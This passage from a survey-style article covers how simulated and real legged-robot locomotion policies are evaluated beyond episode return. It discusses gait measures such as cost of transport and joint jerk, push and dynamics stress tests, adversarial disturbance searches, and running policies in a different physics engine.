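The second addition is a correction module that checks the training statistics every 2.5 million steps and adjusts physical penalties, such as those for using particular joints. The bonus alone raised joint acceleration by 136% and also raised the marks, while the correction module alone lowered joint acceleration by 29.8% and received lower marks.

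The results suggest that good marks did not keep the movement smooth, but the cause of the 136% increase is uncertain. A judge that gives higher marks to jerky movement might seem to explain it, but every step receives the same bonus until the next clip, whatever the body is doing. An average mark of 6 adds 0.05 to every step. The researchers acknowledge that this bonus cannot reward a particular posture or gait and mostly changes how much the policy gains by not falling. With both additions in place, quadrupling the weight on the marks made no measurable difference over 30 seeds.

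The table shows how the complete system changed joint acceleration. In MuJoCo, the comparison is with Prompt2Policy, an earlier method that also uses a vision-language model's marks.

| Test | Change in joint acceleration | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, one extended training run | −59.5% | 1 |
| MuJoCo, new runs from scratch | −7.2% (not significant) | 3 |
| Isaac, same reward weights | −2.2% (not significant) | 3 |
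| Isaac, smoothness term multiplied by 50 | −1.0% (not significant) | 5 |
| Isaac, smoothness term multiplied by 60 | −1.1% (not significant) | 5 |

The headline figure of 59.5% comes from a single run, and the new runs suggest that much of it was luck. Episodes in that run lasted an average of 123.5 steps, or 1.9 seconds, so the figure describes a few strides before a fall. PhySA beat plain PPO more reliably, with 26% lower joint acceleration over three seeds, but its episodes were about 40% shorter. Its policies moved smoothly partly because they held most joints nearly still, which might well look stiff to a viewer.

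The researchers conclude that the gain in smoothness does not carry over to Isaac. The 59.5% gain did not, but the three-seed result in MuJoCo was not significant either, so there may have been little to carry over. They suspect that the way each engine advances time is a major cause. To test this, they retrained the policy in MuJoCo with a time step of 1/60 of a second, instead of dividing each 0.015-second step into five smaller ones as the engine normally does. Measured joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold.

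Their explanation is that small time steps average out the spikes in force when a foot lands, while large time steps leave them in. Because they retrained the policy, the experiment does not show whether the policy behaved differently or the engine registered the same behavior differently. Either way, jerkiness measured in different engines, or in one engine with different settings, is not directly comparable.

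### What an odd gait is evidence of

A common objection to judging policies by eye is that a movement can look natural without being competent. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), 50 people compared videos of two methods on 95 tasks. They sometimes rated a movement as humanlike even when they thought it had failed the task. The paper also warns that the more humanlike policy may not earn the most reward. A robot's motors and weight distribution differ from an animal's, so its best gait may well look strange. Recht's observation that the benchmark gaits look peculiar is therefore weak evidence of poor control.

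The usual reply is that an odd gait is a reason to investigate but isn't conclusive by itself. For example, someone who saw an older Walker2d policy limp might have checked the feet and found that their friction values differed. If a Humanoid seems to step on the spot, its final position shows whether it moved forward. If a foot seems to slide, a researcher can shorten the time step and see whether the sliding stops.

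This reply seems right, since watching takes little effort and the follow-up test provides the real evidence. But this approach catches only faults that look odd. A gait can look natural and still depend on an artifact of the physics engine, and a researcher who investigates only strange movements would never test that gait.

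## Measuring gait quality alongside return

A gait that looks natural may still overheat the motors or load the feet too heavily. Researchers can check for these problems by recording joint angles, torques and ground contacts during a rollout and calculating the gait's properties from them. This takes little extra work in simulation, since the physics engine already computes these quantities.

### The main measures

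In the table, *m* is the body's mass, *g* is gravitational acceleration, and stance time is how long a foot stays on the ground in each stride.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Physical failure it warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport | energy used ÷ (*m* × *g* × distance) | none | high: drained battery, hot motors |
| Joint acceleration | root mean square of the change in joint speed per second | rad/s² | high: shaking, worn gears |
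| Joint jerk | root mean square of the change in joint acceleration per second | rad/s³ | high: shaking, worn gears |
| Action rate | average size of (command − previous command) | same as the command | high: commands too fast for real motors |
| Torque ratio | peak torque ÷ motor's limit | none | near 1: no reserve for a stumble |
| Foot slip | average horizontal speed of a foot while it touches the ground | m/s | high: falls on floors with different friction |
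| Left-right symmetry | shorter average stance time ÷ longer one | none | well below 1: a limp, uneven wear |
| Duty factor | stance time ÷ stride time | none | low: heavy loads on each foot |

A cost of transport of 0.5 means that moving the body one metre takes as much energy as lifting it half a metre. Researchers disagree about how to count the energy. Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot*, multiply each joint's torque by its speed and add up only the positive values, assuming that a robot recovers little energy when a joint brakes. Others subtract the energy absorbed in braking, which gives a lower figure for the same gait. Both methods count only mechanical work, so they leave out the electrical energy a motor uses to hold a joint still.

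Action rate has a widely used relative that splits the commands into frequencies. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced it:

oscillation score = 2 ÷ (*n* × sampling frequency) × sum over *i* of (amplitude*ᵢ* × frequency*ᵢ*)

where *n* is the number of frequencies. Policies that make large, fast changes score high, and a high score usually predicts more expensive use of the motors. Fast commands are a particular concern because, according to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to exploit them for reward, and the resulting jitter makes policies fail on robots.

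Duty factor is linked to load by simple mechanics. Over a whole stride of steady movement, the ground must on average support the body's weight. If N legs share the work equally, the average vertical force on a foot during stance is

*m* × *g* ÷ (N × duty factor)

When each foot of a two-legged robot is on the ground for 60% of the stride (a duty factor of 0.6), the average vertical force on that foot during contact is 0.83 times body weight. At a duty factor of 0.25, it is twice body weight. Peak forces are higher than these averages. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) links spikes in impact force to a risk of hardware damage.

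No single measure of gait quality can replace the others. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), two policies climbing the hardest stairs both used about two thirds of the motors' torque limit, but one policy's action rate was 2.5 times the other's.

### Two policies with nearly the same return

Suppose two policies each move a 15 kg Hopper at 2 m/s for a full episode. Hopper's reward at each step is

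1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of squared commands)

where a command of 1 means full torque. All the numbers in the next table are illustrative.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Average sum of squared commands | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Return | 2,999.9 | 2,998.5 |
| Average motor power | 120 W | 720 W |
| Cost of transport | 0.41 | 2.45 |

Policy A's cost of transport is 120 ÷ (15 × 9.81 × 2), or 0.41. Policy B uses six times as much energy, yet its return is only 1.4 points lower, far less than the usual difference between two seeds.

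Real policies on the Gym tasks show a similar pattern for smoothness. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) reports results for TD3 and SAC, each trained with five seeds. On Walker, SAC's average return was 4,771 and TD3's was 4,596, a difference of less than 4%, but TD3's oscillation score was 2.6 times as high (1.94 against 0.75). On Ant, the two algorithms were close on both measures, so return leaves out more about smoothness on some tasks than on others.

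A higher return can also come with a better gait. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), TD3 and SAC optimized the reward more effectively than PPO and produced more athletic sprinting, with longer strides. The reward was designed to produce realistic sprinting, which may be why return and gait quality improved together.

### Energy use and the choice of gait

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a penalty on energy is enough to produce recognizable gaits. They used the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg, and trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds with this reward:

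20 × target speed − 20 × |forward speed − target speed| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × motor power

The first term is a survival bonus. The formula does not specify how the legs should move, and the researchers gave the policies no recorded motion to copy. A different gait emerged at each speed: walking, trotting with diagonal legs moving together, and bouncing with all four feet off the ground for about half the cycle. The real robot used the same foot sequences as the simulated one.

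The next table compares the energy each policy used per metre in simulation with that of a predictive controller following preprogrammed foot sequences.

| Target speed | Gait | Learned policy | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The savings are large at the two lower speeds and negligible at the highest. The predictive controller did not directly minimize energy, so the comparison does not show how efficient predictive control could be.

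Fu and colleagues also trained policies without the energy term, which is more relevant to benchmark scores because the remaining reward, like Gym's, was for forward movement and survival. All of these policies tapped their feet at high frequency, a gait that could burn out a real robot's motors and did not transfer to hardware. With the energy term in place, torque, foot slip, joint speed and changes in torque all fell during training, although the reward did not include them.

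Energy is therefore a promising single addition to return, but it was not sufficient by itself. When the researchers trained on perfectly flat ground instead of slightly uneven ground, every run with the energy penalty still ended in an unnatural and unstable gait.

They also compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, speed² ÷ (*g* × hip height). Animals of similar shape but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values were 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11, close to the values at which sheep change gait (0.05, 0.30 and 1.10). But the researchers chose the target speeds, which largely determine the Froude numbers, so the finding is that the robot's gait matched an animal's at three comparable speeds. *Trotting robots reveal emergence of animal gait transitions* describes later robot experiments, which suggest that animals may switch gaits to avoid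 falls rather than to save energy.

### Muscle-driven walking and human data

A body modelled on a human allows a direct comparison with measurements of people. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking by learning from biologically plausible objectives*, trained policies that activate simulated muscles. Their reward has three parts:

reward = speed reward − effort − pain

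The speed reward stops rising at 1.2 m/s, a normal walking pace. The effort penalty combines muscle activity cubed, abrupt changes in the signals to the muscles, and the number of active muscles. A strong effort penalty made early training collapse, so the method raises the weight on muscle activity only while the policy is walking well. The pain penalty applies when a joint is forced past its limit or a foot bears more than 1.2 times body weight.

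The "experimental match" measures how human a gait is. The angles of the hips, knees and ankles are averaged over many strides, and the match is the share of the stride in which this average lies within one standard deviation of human data. Even a fairly natural gait can have a low match if its angles are slightly shifted.

| Controller | Muscles | Match with human data | Distance on uneven ground |
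|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reflexes, 2D body | 18 | 0.68 | 2.5 m |
| Learned, 2D body | 18 | 0.67 | 10.4 m |
| Learned, 3D body | 22 | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| Learned, 3D body | 90 | 0.50 | 10.6 m |
| Learned, 3D body in MuJoCo | 80 | 0.43 | not tested |

The first two controllers were about equally humanlike on flat ground, but one went four times as far on uneven ground. A good match with human data therefore does not guarantee robustness. The match scores are also best cases, because the researchers used the match to set the reward weights and report the most humanlike checkpoint from ten training runs.

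Low energy use did not guarantee a humanlike gait either. In an earlier version of the work, *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations in High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Models* (2023), the group tried a reward based on cost of transport. It sometimes led to low muscle activity, but the joint movements matched human data less closely. They suspect that reinforcement learning is flexible enough to find efficient ways of walking that people do not use.

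### Comparing controllers that have no common reward

Researchers can use gait measures to compare controllers that optimize different objectives. Akki and Chen tested a PPO policy and a predictive controller on a simulated Unitree Go1, another 12 kg four-legged robot, walking at 0.5 m/s in MuJoCo. The learned policy's cost of transport was 1.77, compared with 2.99 for the predictive controller. The robot also swayed less from side to side under the learned policy.

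The joint torques showed that the learned policy relied heavily on the knees, while the predictive controller spread the effort over all the leg joints. In push tests, the learned policy withstood pushes of up to 520 newtons from behind, compared with 260 for the predictive controller, but only 210 to 250 newtons from the side, compared with 290 to 340. Akki and Chen attribute the sideways weakness to the reliance on the knees, but they did not test this by training a policy that used its joints more evenly. Their results also appear to come from a single trained policy.

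Their figures also show how hard it is to compare cost of transport between papers. If Fu and colleagues' energy figures are in joules, the cost of transport was about 0.26 for their walking policy and 0.35 for their trotting policy. The value for Akki and Chen's learned policy would then be five to seven times as high, on a robot of the same weight. Some of the gap may be real, since Fu and colleagues trained for low energy use. But their formula lets braking at one joint offset driving at another, and the two groups used different simulators.

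### Calls to report more than return

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Unitree G1 with PPO and with FastTD3, a faster version of TD3, using a reward that others had tuned for PPO. PPO learned a natural walk, but FastTD3 learned to jerk the arms too abruptly for the policy to be used on a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed FastTD3's gait but made PPO walk too slowly. The researchers conclude that episode return "may not capture the practical usefulness of learned policies". They respond by tuning the reward for each algorithm, but they still report their own benchmark results mostly as curves of return.

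Other groups add specific measures. Ko and colleagues want researchers to assess smoothness together with task performance. One variant of their method had by far the lowest oscillation score on Hopper, but its return was 317, compared with 3,078 for the main version. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) replaces the single return with several measures, each with a target, which removes the incentive to keep improving a measure that is already good enough. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares policies at matched speeds, which matters because cost of transport changes with speed. It also reports how much results vary between seeds. These practices are sensible, but none of the proposals is a general standard for which measures benchmark authors should report.

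Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, describe how a robot dog told to trot could earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. They measured seven properties of the gait on a real Unitree Go2, with seven or eight trials per controller. A single gait score would not have shown that their policy had lower joint jerk and a steadier rhythm than Unitree's own predictive controller, while the predictive controller kept diagonal legs more closely in step.

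Papers on real robots now often report such measures. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports cost of transport along with survival, success and whether the robot used the requested gait. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) reports that an added reward cut a real Go2's energy use by nearly 30% with comparable speed tracking. Papers about smoothness, such as *DAMPER*, report both return and oscillation on Gym tasks. But the recent general comparisons of learning algorithms by Fujimoto and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues rank methods by return. Whether researchers report gait quality therefore seems to depend on whether they intend to use the controller.

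### Objections to the measures

Gait measures depend on the simulator and on how researchers process its output. Jerk is especially sensitive. If someone calculates it from joint angles recorded every *h* seconds, an independent error of size ε in each angle produces an error in jerk of about

4.5 × ε ÷ *h*³

An error of 0.001 radians adds about 560 rad/s³ of jerk at 50 recordings per second, and eight times as much at 100. Changing the engine's time step also raised measured joint acceleration nearly fivefold in *PhySA*. Results differ between papers even when the tasks and scores are similar. Ordinary SAC had an oscillation score of 0.71 on Hopper in *DAMPER* but 0.86 in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026). The second paper's smoothing method lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.71, an improvement no larger than the difference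 between the two papers' scores for ordinary SAC.

These are good reasons to compare policies only in the same engine, at the same speed and with the same recording rate. They do not justify reporting return alone, since return also depends on the engine. Researchers also need to state which rollouts they counted. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) calculates cost of transport only for robots that finish the course, so it also lists the success rate, without which a policy that usually fell could look efficient.

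Measures based on animals may also favor the wrong gait for a robot. Fu and colleagues make this point about imitating recorded motion, which can look realistic without being efficient for a particular machine. This is a strong objection to using similarity to human motion as a general standard, but it does not apply to torque limits, foot slip or energy. It partly applies to symmetry and duty factor. For example, a limp in a symmetrical robot needs explaining, but a gallop does not, because gallops are naturally asymmetrical.

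The hardest problem is that any measure researchers report can become a target. Schumacher and colleagues saw this with effort when their simulated walkers bent their knees backward and rested on the joint limits to save muscle activity. The pain penalty fixed this. A robot can also minimize energy by standing still, as Fu and colleagues' robot did early in training. Dividing energy by distance prevents this, and reporting several measures makes it harder to improve one while hiding that another got worse. Researchers can also keep some measures out of training, as *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) does by using human gait data only for evaluation.

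Measuring gait quality alongside return works well for detecting trade-offs between measures, but less well for detecting engine artifacts, because the same engine supplies the data for every measure. If errors in the simulated physics push a body forward, its motors do less work, and its measured cost of transport will be unusually low.

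## Tests with pushes, new terrain and changed dynamics

Return, video and gait measures usually describe a policy in the conditions it trained in. In a stress test, researchers keep the trained policy fixed and vary one factor, such as push force, friction, mass, delay, slope or sensor noise. They run many rollouts at each setting and plot the return or fall rate against that factor.

### Choices in the design

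*Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) plots success rates for three simulated four-legged robots against push force, ground friction and body mass, with lines marking the lowest and highest values used in training. If a policy fails between the lines, training did not achieve its purpose. A failure outside them means the policy has met conditions it was not trained on, and the distance from the nearest line shows how far its ability extends beyond training. An ordinary Gym policy trains with a single value of mass and friction, so any change to either is outside its training range.

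The result also depends on what counts as success. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) varies friction, robot mass, cart mass and wheel damping, with 50 trials for each. A controller passes if its survival rate is at least 30% and its average speed error is at most 0.5. Two of the four controllers failed every test even by this lenient standard, but passing would not show that a robot rarely falls.

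Some changes may also make the task impossible. A Hopper with very weak motors might be unable to hop under any policy. Researchers can check this by training another policy in the changed conditions, as Reda and colleagues did for awkward starting poses. If the second policy succeeds, the first one's failure was avoidable.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

By 2018, several groups had tested whether policies generalize, but each used its own tasks and changes. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a common procedure for six control tasks, including versions of Hopper and HalfCheetah. Each task has a standard version with fixed physics, a random version that draws new values for every episode, and an extreme version that draws them from outside the random range. These are the values for Hopper:

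| Quantity | Standard | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Packer and colleagues measure the share of episodes in which the body travels 20 metres. They don't use return as the measure because a heavier torso changes the body's energy use, and therefore its reward, even if the body walks equally well.

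The paper reports three figures. "Default" is the success rate of a policy trained and tested on the standard version of an environment, and "interpolation" is the success rate of one trained and tested on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates, each from testing a policy on a more varied version than it trained on. For PPO on Hopper, default was 85.5%, interpolation was 39.7% and extrapolation was 10.4%.

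The 85.5% and 39.7% figures come from policies trained differently, so the fall between them shows that PPO had trouble learning to handle varied bodies at all, not that one policy got worse. The real stress test gave only 10.4%. However, Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that policies trained on the standard version would struggle in the random one and fail in the extreme one, and the extreme version changes all three quantities at once. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can succeed on the standard task and fail on variations of it, but not how large a change a typical policy tolerates.

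PPO's averages over all six tasks were much better, at 78%, 71% and 48%, but four of those tasks involve balancing poles, swinging pendulums or driving a car uphill. Adding EPOpt, a method that concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest reward, raised all three averages and nearly doubled PPO's interpolation score on Hopper. A2C, another standard algorithm, usually failed to learn even the standard tasks when combined with EPOpt.

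### Training against an adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained policies to withstand disturbances by adding a second policy, the adversary, which pushes on parts of the body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the first policy's. The two policies take turns learning, and each stays fixed while the other learns. On Hopper, the adversary learned to push horizontally while the foot was in the air and to reduce the foot's grip when it was on the ground.

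The researchers trained 50 policies per task with this method and 50 with ordinary TRPO, then changed the torso's mass and the friction. The ordinary policies' returns fell significantly when the friction differed from its training value, while the adversarially trained policies' returns fell less. The adversarially trained policies also did better against newly trained adversaries, but that test is less independent because they had trained against similar ones. The mass and friction tests are better evidence that the robustness extends to other kinds of change, because neither method varied mass or friction during training.

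### Disturbances in training and disturbances only at test

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) added common problems of real machines to four Control Suite tasks, including ones with a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. Their Real-World RL suite can delay commands or sensor readings, add noise, make a sensor stick at one value or drop out, and change the body's dimensions and friction. They trained two leading algorithms for 30,000 episodes with five seeds per task. Delays of up to 20 time steps, stuck sensors and dropped sensors all lowered the final return.

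Most of these experiments measure how well an algorithm learns to cope with a problem, such as a delay, that is present during training. They don't test how a trained policy handles a problem it hasn't met before. In a separate experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies under normal conditions and then changed one property of the body or its contacts, such as the walker's thigh length or the humanoid's joint damping. In many cases the policy failed completely. But some of the changes were drastic. The suite's widest training range for thigh length runs from less than half the normal value to more than three times it, a change in shape that few robots undergo.

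*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also lets users choose whether a disturbance occurs throughout training or only at test. The benchmark has over 60 tasks, including the Gym bodies, and can disturb the policy's observations, its commands, its reward or the environment itself. On HalfCheetah, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the commands. PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise increased, and it fell more when training had not included the noise.

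The type of disturbance also mattered. In one test on Ant, a language model received the current state and reward, then gave the policy a false state. This lowered PPO's return more than random noise from the same range did. Tests with random noise can therefore overstate robustness, even when the size of the noise is realistic.

### Several gaits that all work in training

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, investigated whether gaits that do equally well in training also do equally well in conditions they weren't trained on. They trained a single policy for the Unitree Go1 on flat ground only, with eight extra inputs that let an operator choose the gait by setting the timing of the feet, step frequency, body height and tilt, stance width, and how high the feet swing.

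On the real robot, each of three gaits handled one new condition and failed in another. With quick steps, the robot could sprint on slippery ground but fell when someone shoved its legs. With a low gait and a wide stance, it withstood the shoves. It needed slow steps with a high foot swing for stairs, but that gait failed in the slippery sprint.

These were demonstrations, and the differences in simulation were smaller. The next table compares flat ground with randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high, which the policy had not been trained on. The speed score is the reward for following the commanded velocity, as a share of the maximum. Survival is the average time before a failure, as a share of a ten-second episode. The last row shows a separate policy trained without gait instructions.

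| Gait | Speed score, flat | Speed score, platforms | Survival, flat | Survival, platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting (diagonal legs together) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Pacing (legs on one side together) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Pronking (all four legs together) | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Bounding (front legs, then hind legs) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| No gait instructions | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

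The robot did not fall on flat ground with any gait, so survival there could not distinguish the gaits. The speed score was highest for the policy without gait instructions, but that policy lasted less time on the platforms than trotting or pacing did. The best gait also depends on the goal, since pronking followed the commanded velocity best on platforms while trotting survived longest. The flat-ground scores were somewhat informative, as bounding had the lowest speed score there and tied for the shortest survival on platforms. But someone choosing by training reward alone would not have picked the most robust gait and could not have known which gait suits stairs or shoves.

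### Searching for disturbances that topple a robot

Tests with random disturbances may miss a controller's weaknesses. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to search for sequences of small disturbances that make a controller fail. They tested two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

The simpler controller walked forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground in simulation, with pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction. Four standard tests applied a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes every two seconds, or a brief impact. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials, but the learned sequence of pushes toppled the robot every time.

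In a separate contest, 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds each had five minutes to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks, which also let them override its steering commands. Only three succeeded. The successful attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for a learned attack under similar restrictions.

The second controller had performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in real underground environments, and it rarely failed in the field. This time the search could change the steering commands by up to 0.5 m/s, add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet. Within these limits, no single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but every combination of two types did.

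Shi and colleagues then used only false orientation readings and changed commands, which they could reproduce on the real robot. In both simulation and reality, the robot stayed up with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees. This agreement shows that the weakness was not just a peculiarity of the simulator.

The success of combined disturbances also shows a limit of ordinary stress tests, which vary one factor at a time. Testing five factors separately at ten settings each takes 50 sets of rollouts, while testing every combination takes 100,000. If the disturbances can also change from moment to moment, no list of settings can cover them all, so testers need some kind of search.

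### Recent robustness tests

Some tests on real robots are now severe. In *PACE* (2026), researchers added weight to a four-legged robot until it could no longer complete a walking trial. The baseline policy carried 7.5 kg and failed at 8 kg. The new method carried 11.5 kg, almost the robot's own mass of 11.6 kg. The researchers describe such large payloads as unseen in training, so this result is stronger evidence than a pass within the training range. *Booster Gym* (2025) reports that a real humanoid withstood being hit by a 10 kg weight dropped from a metre away while it stepped in place, and that it walked on a 10-degree slope.

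Other groups reduce a push test to one number. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest impulse (force multiplied by duration) that a humanoid survives in 80% of trials. Its method raised this impulse by 16.7% over the strongest alternative. A single number is easy to compare, but it can hide weakness to pushes from some directions. While walking forward, the humanoid in *HuMBLE* (2026) withstood stronger pushes from the front and back than from the sides, so researchers should also report the result for each direction.

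*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tests a kind of change that training never included. A baseline humanoid policy commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s reached 0.72 m/s under normal conditions and 0.63 m/s with the highest joint damping and friction used in training. The researchers then added stiffness to the joints, an effect that varying damping and friction cannot imitate. Policies trained with the paper's new method kept walking with every seed.

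There is still no standard set of tests. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) says that research on assessing the robustness of legged robots remains limited compared with research on improving it. *HUMANO* (2026) lists many recent humanoid benchmarks but identifies only HumanoidArena as a study of robustness to disturbances. Since most groups choose their own pushes, loads and pass marks, their results usually cannot be compared.

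### How much a pass or a failure proves

Failure under a mild change is strong evidence against competence if the policy is claimed to work under the changed conditions. If a walker falls when the floor becomes slightly more slippery, its return on the original floor was a poor guide to its ability to walk.

Passing such a test supports a narrower conclusion. By the same arithmetic as for spotting falls in video clips, a robot that survives 1,000 randomly chosen pushes probably has a true fall rate below about 0.3%, but only for pushes chosen in the same way. Shi and colleagues' simpler controller passed this kind of test and still fell every time to other pushes that were no stronger. They also retrained the competition controller with some of the attacks they had found, and new searches then found no attack that toppled it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. This is encouraging,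 but their search can also miss weaknesses, as they acknowledge.

Worst-case disturbances may never occur in use, because an accidental series of pushes is unlikely to match one that a search algorithm has tailored to a particular controller. Shi and colleagues address this concern by limiting the size and speed of the disturbances to what robots meet in the field. On flat indoor ground, they measured errors of almost 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its orientation, so errors of the necessary size do occur. They conclude that the risk of such failures in operation is "non-negligible".

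This shows that the size of the errors is realistic, but not that the whole sequence is. Toppling the robot also required badly timed steering commands, and the controller's good record in the field suggests that such coincidences are rare. A worst-case search is therefore a poor guide to how often a robot will fall. It is more useful for finding weaknesses to repair, and for cases where even one fall would be unacceptable.

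An adversarial search also needs the right objective. Shi and colleagues found that an adversary rewarded only for lowering the controller's reward, as in Pinto and colleagues' method, made the robot follow its commands badly but did not make it fall. Stress tests should therefore report both low returns and falls.

### Whether robustness costs return

Many researchers expect robust policies to score lower under normal conditions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that policies designed for the worst case tend to be overly conservative, and *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) says that domain randomization "trades optimality for robustness". If this is right, ranking policies by their return under normal conditions favors less robust policies.

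Pinto and colleagues' results do not show a consistent drop in performance. The table gives the average return of each method's best policy when tested without disturbances.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |

Packer and colleagues similarly found that training on varied physics sometimes improved success on the standard task. After Shi and colleagues retrained the competition controller, its average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains. Margolis and Agrawal did find worse performance on flat ground. Over a range of commands, their policy with gait instructions scored 0.92 for forward and sideways speed and 0.70 for turning when trotting, compared with 0.94 and 0.76 for the policy without gait instructions.

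These findings are compatible with a trade-off. If adversarial training gives a higher return on the standard HalfCheetah task, ordinary training must have failed to find the best policy for that task, and the disturbances helped find a better one. The trade-off should become visible only when ordinary training gets close to the highest achievable return. It may therefore matter more at the top of a leaderboard, where small gains in return could come from fitting one exact set of masses and friction values more closely.

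## Running the same policy in a different physics engine

Stress tests change the floor, the load or the pushes but normally keep the same physics engine, so a gait that depends on an engine artifact could pass all of them. In an engine swap, also called sim-to-sim transfer, researchers run a finished policy, without retraining, in a physics engine other than the one it trained in.

### Why a second engine can expose an artifact

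Every engine approximates contact, and different engines make different errors. If a simulated body runs fast because of an error in how one engine computes contact, it should slow down or fall in an engine without that error. If the body relies only on physics that both engines compute well, it should keep running.

In 2015, Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared five engines (Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX) by running the same models in each. Each engine did best on the kind of system it was designed for, with MuJoCo ahead on the robotics tests and the game engines ahead on the tests typical of games. The three researchers had also developed MuJoCo, so they were not neutral, but their general finding is a good reason not to treat any one engine as the correct one.

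Physics engines can diverge within the duration of a single command. *VMimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) started a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid from the same states in several engines and advanced each by 0.02 seconds. Velocities in Genesis, a newer engine, typically differed from MuJoCo's by about 5%, and by about 10% when parts of the robot touched each other. MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, differed from the original by about one part in a million.

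Small differences can add up over an episode. *PolySim* derives a limit on how much a policy's return can change between a simulator and the real world, and the same algebra works for two engines:

difference in return ≤ γ ÷ (1 − γ) × L × Δ

Here Δ is the largest difference between the next states that the two engines compute from the same state and command. L measures how sharply the policy's future reward changes when the body's state changes slightly. A reward's weight is multiplied by γ, often 0.99, for each step into the future. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99, so even a small Δ allows a large loss if the gait is sensitive. But this is only an upper limit, and a steady gait may correct most of the differences.

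If a policy succeeds in engine A and fails in engine B, it may have exploited an error in A. There are at least three other explanations:

- Engine B has an error of its own that breaks a sound gait.
- The two set-ups do not match, for example because the motors are weaker in B.
- The policy is fragile, and a change of similar size inside A would also make it fail.

Researchers can check for these by training a new policy in B to see whether the task is possible there, comparing the settings one by one, and running stress tests in A. They can also shorten the time step in A, which directly tests for errors caused by simulating time in discrete steps.

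### What has to stay the same

Running a policy in a second physics engine shows the engine's effect only if little else changes. *PolySim*, which trains one policy in several simulators at once, has to translate the robot description, friction, motor gains, gravity and time step into each simulator's settings, and convert units so that an angle in radians isn't treated as degrees. A mistake in any of these could make it look as if the policy had exploited the original engine.

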